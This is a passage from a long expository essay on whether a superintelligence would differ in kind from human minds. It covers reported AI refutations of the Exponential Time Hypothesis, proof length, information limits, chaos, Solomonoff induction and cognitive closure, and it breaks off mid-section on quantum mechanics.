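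So far, computers have checked these proofs more thoroughly than people have. Both companies published formal proofs in Lean. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that volunteers ran both through independent proof checkers. Neither company had proved its result for a standard model of a computer, but outside researchers did so in early November. OpenAI's formal proof also establishes a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it.

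People still have to check that the formal statement in each Lean proof is the negation of the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams are organizing a public examination. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that their participation is not a certification. They had given no verdict by 7 November, and Novaknown knew of no human confirmation as of 28 November.

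Experts differ on how much weight to give this. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he has not verified the proof but considers it safe to assume the hypothesis is "toast". He adds that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler versions. Brunner and colleagues also treat the hypothesis as false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously calls the results "candidate refutations". The independent machine checks make a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, so the hypothesis is probably false.

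Even so, searches will still take a lot of computation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with the help of Claude, estimates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats older ones. After several improvements, the estimate for formulas with only as many clauses as statements is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. Nobody could write down such a formula, because that is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) statements. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat older ones on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ statements.

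Many other problems do not benefit. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through n cities), because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many additional statements. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. A natural translation uses about n log n statements for n points, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving of only about √(log n)/log log n.

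The result is relevant to Gödel's question. Fortnow credits Bernardo Subercaseaux with observing that if a machine can do a task by guessing an answer and checking it in T steps, an ordinary machine could do it without guessing in 2^t steps, where t is slightly less than T. Finding a proof is one such task, but the saving again appears only at enormous sizes, and the number of steps is still far above the n² Gödel hoped for.

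Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. They prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. For a million statements, an algorithm with c = 0.99 would lower the exponent only from 1,000,000 to about 871,000, and the conjecture rules out even that kind of improvement. Many of the lower bounds that people had derived from the ETH also follow from the older conjecture in a slightly weaker form.

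Still, the refutations are a reason not to treat such conjectures as laws. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Williams had long been sceptical of the ETH, but Paturi was surprised. P ≠ NP is also just a conjecture. A superintelligence might find a fast algorithm where we expect none, and people could then run it too.

### Theorems with no short proof

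Even a perfect search is useless if every proof of a theorem is too long to write down. Gödel announced in 1936 that theorems provable in a weaker system can have much shorter proofs in a stronger one. A variant of his unprovable statement shows how this can happen.

Let S be a consistent system with enough arithmetic, and let G be the statement "S has no proof of G with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had a proof that short, S could also prove, by checking it symbol by symbol, that the proof exists and G is false. S would then be inconsistent, so there is no such proof and G is true. S can prove G by checking that no string with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of G. But this proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, because G is true. If we add the axiom "S is consistent", the argument in this paragraph becomes a proof of G that should fit in a book.

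Replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with a much larger number that is equally easy to describe makes the first proof much longer but hardly affects the second. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that such shortening is typical. If we add to Peano arithmetic any axiom that it cannot prove, the proofs of some theorems that were already provable become shorter by more than any computable function can bound.

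### Boolos's curious inference

The statement G is rather artificial. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that does not mention proofs. In terms of a row of numbered dominoes, it has two main premises: domino 1 falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. The conclusion is that domino number f(5, 5) falls, where the remaining premises define f:

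- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The first values look harmless.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2…, with 65,536 twos |

The number f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table. The conclusion follows in first-order logic, so by the completeness theorem it has a first-order proof. The obvious proof goes from each domino to the next. There are shorter proofs, but Boolos showed that the number of symbols in any first-order proof is at least the last number in the table. A stack of just five twos is already about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, so the universe could not hold any of these proofs.

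A proof in second-order logic, which lets us talk about all properties of numbers, takes one paragraph. Call a number reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. Falling is such a property, so every domino with a reachable number falls. We only have to show that f(5, 5) is reachable.

Call n safe if f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The number 1 is safe, because f(1, x) starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time. If n is safe, then so is n + 1, because f(n + 1, 1) is 2 and each later value is f(n, y), where y is the value before it, so each value is reachable if the previous one is. Therefore every reachable number is safe. Since 5 is reachable, it is safe, so f(5, 5) is reachable and the domino falls.

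This is the strongest reason to think that better principles can make a difference in kind. A mind that could reason about properties as well as use the first-order rules would need a minute to prove the conclusion from these premises, while one limited to the first-order rules would never finish a proof, even if it turned every star into a computer.

But humans can use the second-order proof too, and a human found it. Boolos thought our readiness to accept the inference shows that we do not recognize logical consequences just by following first-order rules. A first-order reasoner could also use the shortcut by accepting axioms about collections of numbers, including one that guarantees that the collection of safe numbers exists. The short proof would then be a first-order proof from more premises. This fits the argument from uniform logic, which allows a superior mind to have better premises.

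Thinking of the right property is much harder than using it. In 2023 Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues reported that automatic provers could find short proofs of Boolos's inference if people supplied suitable definitions. Humans are probably in the same position with other theorems. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result implies that whatever consistent axioms we accept, some of their consequences have proofs too long to fit in the universe, but would have short proofs if we added a stronger axiom. A superintelligence might know such an axiom, and if it told us, we could read the short proofs.

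### When a difference in degree is large enough

Under the strict definition, two minds differ only in degree even if one needs a page to prove what the other could prove only with more symbols than the universe can hold. Aaronson's point about knowledge suggests that this definition misses something important, because "with any finite amount of added time" can mean more time than anyone will ever have. But if every sufficiently large gap is a difference in kind, then a person with a pencil differs in kind from the same person without one.

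It seems more useful to ask whether one mind still has an advantage after it tells the other what it found. An advantage in finding short proofs mostly disappears, because checking them takes little work. The advantage of a better principle also disappears if the other mind can understand the principle and has good reason to accept it. A reader can check a 200-terabyte proof, but only with a computer.

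Sometimes even a long proof is unnecessary. Suppose a colour-blind person doubts that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that a similar exchange of questions and answers works for a huge class of problems. One is determining which player can force a win in a board game that ends after a moderate number of moves. Nobody knows how to give a short proof of the answer in every case. A very powerful mind could still convince a much weaker one of the answer, with a tiny chance of error, although the weaker mind might not learn why it is true.

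In this practical sense, a difference in search ability could count as a difference in kind if humans with computers could neither find a truth nor check it after a superintelligence told them. Some truths may be like this, for example if any convincing check would take more computing power than humans have. But if the superintelligence's advantage came from having a larger computer, humans could catch up by building one of the same size.

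## What reasoning cannot do without information

### The scandal of deduction

A mind that could find every proof instantly would still learn only what follows from its premises. In the early 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka asked how anybody can learn even that much if the premises of a valid inference already contain its conclusion. Philosophers had long called the problem of justifying induction a scandal, and Hintikka called this puzzle the "scandal of deduction".

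Measuring information makes the puzzle worse. In 1952 Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. In their theory, summarized in *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (Lastras, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a statement with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the four cases in the Maria example are equally likely. "Maria is at home or in the office" excludes one of the four and carries 0.42 bits. "Maria is not at home" excludes two of the remaining three and adds another 1.58. Only one case is left, so the conclusion that she is in the office excludes nothing and carries 0 bits. By the same measure, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis gives no information to anyone who already accepts the axioms.

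Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information counts only the cases that are possible. Surface information also counts descriptions that contain a contradiction nobody has exposed yet. A deduction can expose such a contradiction, which increases our surface information but not our depth information. Hintikka thought that this happens only in some first-order reasoning, and that inferences we can check with a truth table add nothing. In 2009 Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected to the claim about truth tables, because a table for a hundred statements is far too long for anyone to fill in.

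The objection is convincing, but it concerns how much work a deduction takes. Deduction does not help us find out which of the possible worlds we live in, because it only rules out descriptions that were never possible.

### What a perfect reasoner still needs to hear

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory gives the number of bits needed to transmit a message. Shannon deliberately left out what the message means and what the receiver might deduce from it. In *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory*, Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026) add a receiver who can reason. Alice knows more than Bob and wants him to be able to prove a certain conclusion. Bob can derive everything that follows from what he knows. The problem is to find the fewest bits Alice can send that let him prove the conclusion.

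Suppose Maria is in one of six rooms, and Bob must be able to prove that she is not in a particular one of the others. Alice knows both rooms, and Bob knows neither. Naming either room takes 3 bits, because 2 bits can distinguish only four rooms. But Alice and Bob can agree in advance to label the rooms AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Alice then sends a letter that is in the label of Maria's room but not in the label of the other room. Such a letter always exists, and sending one of four letters takes 2 bits. If Maria is in AB and the other room is BC, Alice sends A. Bob concludes that Maria is in AB, AC or AD, so he can rule out BC, BD and CD.

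Lastras and colleagues call this the "less is more" paradox: Alice sends fewer bits than it would take to state the conclusion, and Bob can prove more than the conclusion. For a large number of possible cases, they prove that the cheapest method needs about Λ(s, r − q) bits per case, where

Λ(a, b) = a·log₂((a + b)/a) + b·log₂((a + b)/b).

Here s is the average share of cases that Alice's knowledge leaves open, q is the share in which the conclusion is true, and r is the share that Bob's knowledge leaves open. In the example, s is 1/6, q is 5/6 and r is 1, which gives a third of a bit per room, or 2 bits in total. Some method needs only this many bits however the cases are distributed, but the proof that no method needs fewer applies only if the cases are independent of each other.

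If the conclusion adds nothing to what Bob knows, q equals r and he needs zero bits. Otherwise he needs a positive number of bits, even though he is already a perfect reasoner, and a superintelligence in his place would need just as many.

Someone with wrong beliefs needs more information to correct them. Suppose Alice's knowledge leaves 10% of the cases open. If Bob's beliefs are correct and leave 11% open, she can bring him up to her level by sending very little information. If he has instead settled on a different 11% that includes none of hers, she has to send about nine times as much, according to the formula. Lastras and colleagues call this part of their model an "unrealistic cartoon", and the whole theory so far applies only when the number of cases is finite.

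The physicist Richard Feynman asked which one sentence we should pass on if a catastrophe destroyed all other scientific knowledge. He chose the statement that all things are made of atoms. Survivors could rebuild a great deal of science from it, but not by deduction alone. For instance, the sentence does not imply the mass of the electron, so they would have to measure it.

### Data that fit several hypotheses

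Some uncertainties would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Econometricians call this an identification problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives an example from a US election poll in May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump.

Out of every 1,000 people, then, about 14 responded and 7 or 8 of them supported Trump. If none of the other 986 supported him, his true support was about 0.7%. If all of them did, it was 99.4%. A poll of a million people would give a more exact figure for those who respond, but the range would stay just as wide, because its width is the share of people who don't respond.

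Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski do not find this credible and recommend weaker assumptions. For example, if support among the majority who did not respond is within five percentage points of support among respondents, the true figure is between 49.5% and 59.3%. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but are harder to believe. Medicine has a similar problem, since nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on another. Randomized trials solve this problem for the average patient, but only if people take the treatment they were assigned and stay in the trial.

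Nobody who follows American politics would believe that Trump's support was 0.7%, because they have information besides the poll. A superintelligence could also use other information, such as how earlier polls went wrong or records about the people who didn't respond. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on today's machine learning will become better than humans at choosing credible assumptions. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning research usually fills in missing values using the same questionable assumption that pollsters make. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and they allow that some approach nobody can yet imagine might do better. But their range of 0.7% to 99.4% is the same whoever does the reasoning, and narrowing it requires an added assumption or a different kind of data.

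### Errors that grow

Sometimes we know the laws and have good data, and still cannot predict what will happen. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least 5 cm wide. If the ball lands slightly off the expected point, it hits the disk at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles the difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown at least fivefold. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

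Heninger's conclusion that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces rests partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and it overstates what the principle implies. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although the atoms in the ball and the disks move much farther than that. This extra precision, ten million times finer than an atom, would add only about ten bounces.

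Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that measuring such a system more precisely extends predictions only logarithmically. In pinball, for example, predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision. Their main example is the weather, and they write that simulations of it become useless after about ten days. That was too pessimistic, since in 2024 Google DeepMind's AI model GenCast made better forecasts than the leading conventional system up to 15 days ahead, but this extends the range only by days. Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable even for a superintelligence, though they consider the question largely unsolved.

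Chaos is less of an obstacle to control than to prediction. Good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can also keep a chaotic system close to a regular motion. A mind that could nudge the ball after each bounce would not have to predict twelve bounces ahead, but it would have to keep measuring where the ball is.

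### Observations that nobody has made

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. Tycho Brahe, the best astronomical observer before the telescope, preferred a system in which the Sun moves around the Earth and the other planets move around the Sun. Given the same orbits, both systems put every planet in the same place in our sky. But nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year only if the Earth moves.

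Brahe looked for this shift with instruments accurate to about a sixtieth of a degree and found none. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a nearby star, and it was about 200 times smaller than Brahe's margin of error. A superintelligence with only Brahe's records could not have found the shift, because the records didn't contain it.

It could have told people what to measure, but measurements take time. According to Genewein and colleagues, one of the basic limits on a superintelligence is that an experiment runs in real time unless somebody can simulate it accurately enough. For example, a trial to find out whether a drug still protects patients after ten years takes ten years.

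Even without the measurement, a superintelligence might have guessed that the Earth moves, for example because this led to a simpler theory of the planets. Perhaps a better mind would make such guesses more accurately.

### Is there a better kind of induction?

Induction leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. Unlike a valid inference, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the argument from uniform logic does not cover it. Two minds could accept the same valid inferences and have the same data but still make different predictions.

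In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what many researchers consider the ideal method of prediction. His reasoner treats every program for a universal machine as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. As the data come in, it discards every program whose output doesn't match. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possible symbol and compares the totals.

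Suppose a program of 1,000 bits produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The reasoner always predicts the symbol with more weight, so each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the program that produces the sequence always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The reasoner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes over the whole sequence.

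Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for data with a random element. His method gives a probability for each next symbol. The squared differences between these probabilities and the true ones add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Genewein and colleagues describe the method as the most data-efficient one possible on average over all computable environments. But this average uses the weights that Solomonoff's method itself gives to the environments, so the method's optimality depends on those weights.

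The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter program. If the interpreter has 1,000 bits, switching machines can increase the bound on the number of mistakes by 1,000, which hardly matters for an endless sequence but matters a great deal when someone has little data. We could design a universal machine on which the shortest program predicts that the Sun will rise every day until next Tuesday and never again. With that machine, Solomonoff's method would predict that the Sun will not rise on Wednesday.

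Dominitz and Manski see no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A partial answer is that probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so anyone who spreads them over infinitely many programs must give almost all the long ones very little. But this doesn't determine which short programs should get the most probability, and that choice decides the prediction when there is little data.

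Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, either. To know the weights, we would have to know which programs will eventually output the observed data, and no program can determine this in every case, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Real minds have to use approximations, and every approximation fails on some sequence. As in the halting-problem argument, we can write a program that always outputs the opposite of what a given computer-run predictor predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step.

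A different predictor could learn this sequence, but it will fail in the same way on some other sequence. The program that generates that other sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Shane Legg inferred in 2006 that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. This limit resembles Chaitin's limit on proofs. A larger mind could therefore learn patterns that a smaller one would always get wrong. By the strict definition this is still a difference in degree, because a person with enough paper could run the larger mind's program if somebody supplied it.

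The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, show that all learning methods do equally well on unobserved cases when averaged equally over every possible relationship between the observed and unobserved cases. Suppose each symbol in a sequence is 0 or 1, and we have seen 0, 0, 0 and want to predict the fourth. Of the sixteen possible four-symbol sequences, only 0000 and 0001 begin this way. If all sixteen are equally likely, someone who expects the pattern to continue does no better than someone who expects it to break.

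This average is strange because it treats all sequences as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the past has nothing to do with the future. Our world doesn't seem to be like that, and some learning methods clearly do better in it than others because their starting assumptions suit it. A superintelligence might have much better starting assumptions than we do, but it would either have got them from experience, in which case it would have more information, or have them by luck, like a machine that happens to have a true axiom in its program.

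### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, famously claims that a superintelligence reasoning by the rules of probability and watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. He does not claim that it would believe the theory, only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and Newton's mechanics might still seem more likely.

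In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger titotal argues that a few frames of the apple falling would not be enough. Those frames fit many explanations, and one of the simplest is that things fall with a constant acceleration. Nothing in them requires Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, let alone curved spacetime.

Some arithmetic supports titotal. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. Suppose that each pixel covers one millimetre and that the apple starts from rest. It falls about 5 millimetres between the first and second frames and 16 between the second and third. Its acceleration can be estimated only from the difference between these distances, 11 millimetres. If each position is uncertain by half a pixel, this difference is uncertain by up to 2 millimetres, so the acceleration could be anything from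 8 to 12 metres per second squared. The superintelligence would need to know the scale of the picture and the frame rate to get even this estimate. Over such a short fall, the weakening of gravity with height changes the apple's position by less than the width of an atom, and the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by a similarly tiny amount.

A reasoner can think of a hypothesis without having evidence for it. Suppose a reasoner considers Newton's theory a million times more likely than general relativity. Evidence changes this ratio only if the two theories assign different probabilities to what the reasoner sees. Since both predict the same pixels, the ratio is still a million to one after the third frame, and more such frames would not change it.

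For someone who uses Solomonoff's method, Yudkowsky's claim is true but trivial. Every theory that a program can simulate is on the list before the video's first frame, so the apple adds nothing to it. A mind with limited time has to find the theory first. It could do so by exploring mathematics. As Yudkowsky points out, Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry long before Einstein needed it. A very capable mind might construct general relativity without having seen an apple, but it would probably construct many other theories too, and the video would not show which one is true.

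Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the laws of physics would fit into a kilobyte or so, while a few images contain megabytes, which should be more than enough to single them out. But most of those megabytes describe the particular apple, the light and the camera. The rest help only where rival theories predict different pixels. There may be more such cases than titotal allows, since the colours and shadows in a picture also depend on physics. A superintelligence could probably learn a surprising amount about light from a single photograph, but to learn about gravity it would need a better instrument than a webcam.

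### Truths that were already in the data

Still, humans have not extracted everything from the data they have. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, reduces platelet clumping and helps blood vessels relax. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, clumping platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. Both groups of papers were available to anyone, but apparently nobody had connected their findings before.

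A small controlled trial in 1989 partly supported him. Fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's syndrome on its own tolerate cold for longer, but it did not help those whose symptoms came from another disease.

A machine that had read all of medicine could look for such connections systematically. Ten thousand topics form about 50 million pairs, far too many for human researchers to consider. This advantage requires no new observations. But Swanson's step was not a valid inference. Fish oil could have had all those effects and still been useless against Raynaud's syndrome, so somebody had to test it on patients.

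In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. In 1859 Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit also deviated from Newton's theory, and he again inferred an unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein explained the deviation in 1915 with general relativity. Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way both times, and it took observations to show that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

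Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of observations we need. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments. If each experiment has a yes-or-no result that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten experiments are enough. A superintelligence might be able to design those ten where we would need hundreds. But nine would not always be enough, even for a superintelligence, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 hypotheses.

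## Are some concepts closed to human minds?

Experiments can single out the true hypothesis only if somebody has thought of it. A Roman engineer could not have asked whether a water mill conserves energy, however good his logic and his measurements, because nobody had the concept of energy yet. But he could have learned the concept, as schoolchildren do now. Cognitive closure would be worse, because no amount of teaching, time or evidence could give a mind the concept it lacks.

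### Reasons to expect closed concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that every mind is "epistemically bounded". Any mind has some built-in structure that restricts the ideas it can form, and therefore the hypotheses it can consider. Those ideas may not include all the ones needed to state the truth. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his conclusion that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

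The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) bases a similar view on biology in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that genes likewise give us some mental abilities and rule out others. Rats never learn to run a maze based on the prime numbers, because they cannot form the concept. Chomsky calls a question a "problem" for a species that can in principle answer it and a "mystery" for one that cannot. Our mysteries might be easy problems for an intelligence with a different structure. He considers all this a truism for anyone who accepts that humans are organisms.

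It may be a truism that human minds have a fixed structure, but that does not imply that any truths are out of their reach. A universal machine also has a fixed structure, yet it can carry out every effective procedure. Chomsky warns that "infinite" does not mean "limitless", since English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. But English speakers can translate Greek, so the example does not show that anything is closed to them. We still need a reason to think humans are more like the rat than the universal machine.

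In *The View From Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that there could be facts we can never conceive. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity. If everybody were like that, space would still be curved, but nobody could conceive of it. We could be in the same position relative to cleverer beings, and the facts we were missing would exist even if those beings did not. Nagel was partly answering Davidson, who saw no grounds for speaking of a language we could not translate. Nagel's example shows that some concepts could be closed to us, but not that any are.

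### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn says he thinks human minds are closed to the truth about how the brain produces consciousness. To illustrate this, he imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of sense impressions. It could notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. The physical world would always baffle it, even though freezing has a natural explanation.

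McGinn argues that we are in a similar position with consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how it produces consciousness. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. We can look for P only through introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection shows us our pains and colour experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Our senses show us things in space, and nothing we could perceive in the brain would make it clear why the brain is conscious.
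5. Scientists also infer things they cannot perceive, but only to explain what they do perceive. Physical data need only physical explanations, so such inferences never lead to P.
6. Humans therefore cannot form the concept of P.

Premise 4 rests mainly on a challenge to the reader to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, concludes that the thesis expresses an intuition and is not really an argument, and says that McGinn acknowledges this. Premise 5 is also doubtful, because researchers compare brain data with what people say they are experiencing, and a concept that explained the match might not come from either source alone.

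McGinn allows for one exception, mathematical concepts, which do not seem to come from perception or introspection. A mind that formed all its concepts the way humans form mathematical ones, including its concepts of brains and pains, might therefore find the problem easy. But McGinn does not show that humans could never use their own ability to form mathematical concepts to find P.

If he is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily do better than we do. He says that even a large increase in general intelligence would not help a mind that still formed its concepts of the world from perception and introspection, as ours does.

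McGinn's second argument draws on Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. A complete theory of consciousness would explain what bats experience when they find their way by echoes. To understand that part, we would have to know what the experience is like, and McGinn thinks only a creature with similar experiences can know this. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour had not helped him understand what colours really are.

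This is probably the best candidate for a closed concept. But some philosophers hold that Nordby lacked the ability to recognize and imagine red and was not missing any fact. Nagel also hoped that people might one day develop concepts to explain to someone blind from birth what seeing is like. McGinn doubts that such concepts are possible and adds that, even if they were, they would not explain how experience depends on the brain.

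### Having a theory without grasping it

Boudry and colleagues think McGinn and Chomsky confuse representational closure, where we can never develop an accurate theory of some part of the world, with imaginative closure, where we may have the theory but can never grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims the correct theory of mind and brain is inaccessible, but much of his evidence is that the subject bewilders us. An earlier paper, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017), made the same objection to McGinn's whole list of closed problems, which also includes the self and free will.

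Tools and collaboration let people represent more than they could unaided. Geiger counters detect radiation that our senses miss, and computer models simulate a climate too complex for anyone to work out in their head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, but the physicists involved understand it collectively. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that human brains, which evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, will never understand curved spacetime. The extraterrestrials would have been wrong, because humans now understand it with brains that have hardly changed since.

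We can even borrow concepts from those who understand them better. In 1975 Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell them apart. If a superintelligence discovered a property P and told us that octopuses have it and thermostats don't, we could repeat this and it would be true, even though we would know very little about P.

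Chomsky would reply that science has succeeded partly by lowering its standards. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Later physicists got used to it and, according to Chomsky, gave up on making the world itself intelligible and settled for theories they could understand.

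That is a fair description of what happened after Newton, but general relativity later removed the instant action at a distance that he found absurd. In that theory, matter curves the spacetime around it, and changes in the curvature spread at the speed of light. The explanation Newton lacked was therefore not closed to humans forever, although finding it took more than two centuries and a new concept.

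### Escaping from a sealed sphere

Four-dimensional geometry is an example of a theory that people can use without picturing its objects. Moving a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a tesseract. People can count the tesseract's parts without visualizing it. Each of the cube's 8 corners has a starting and a finishing position, which gives 16 corners. Each of the cube's 12 edges also has two positions, and each corner traces a new edge, which gives 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The faces and cells can be counted in the same way.

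| | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The same kind of bookkeeping proves things that seem impossible. Suppose a fly is at the centre of a sealed hollow sphere of radius one metre. We describe each point by four numbers, and the sphere's surface consists of the points at distance 1 from the centre whose fourth number is 0. The fly starts at (0, 0, 0, 0) and moves one metre in the fourth direction, to (0, 0, 0, 1). It then flies to (2, 0, 0, 1) and drops back to (2, 0, 0, 0). It is now outside the sphere and never touched the surface, because its fourth number was 1 when it was one metre from the centre in the three ordinary directions.

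Most people can check every step of this and still cannot picture the fly escaping. The same person can therefore have full representational access to a subject and almost no imaginative access. But practice seems to improve imaginative access. Alicia Boole Stott, who had no university education, worked out in the late nineteenth century that four-dimensional space has exactly six regular solids. She built cardboard models of their three-dimensional slices, which matched the results the mathematician Pieter Schoute had calculated.

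### Quantum mechanics and its disputed meaning

People agree about how to use quantum mechanics but disagree about what it describes. Suppose a device lets each particle in a beam take either an upper or a lower path. The paths meet at a second device of the same kind, which sends each particle to detector A or detector B. If we block either path, a quarter of the particles reach A. If each particle took only one path, opening both should raise this to a half. But when the paths have the right lengths, no particles reach A.

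The theory predicts this by assigning each path to A a number called an amplitude, here 1/2 for the upper path and −1/2 for the lower. The probability of reaching A is the square of the sum of the amplitudes for the open paths. With only the upper path open, it is (1/2)² = 1/4, and with both open, it is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0. In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, which makes the calculations harder, but any physics student can learn to do them.

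Physicists disagree about what happens between the two devices. In the pilot-wave theory, each particle takes one path, guided by a wave that takes both. In the many-worlds interpretation, both possibilities are real. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, only 36% chose the most popular answer, the Copenhagen interpretation, and 15% chose many worlds.

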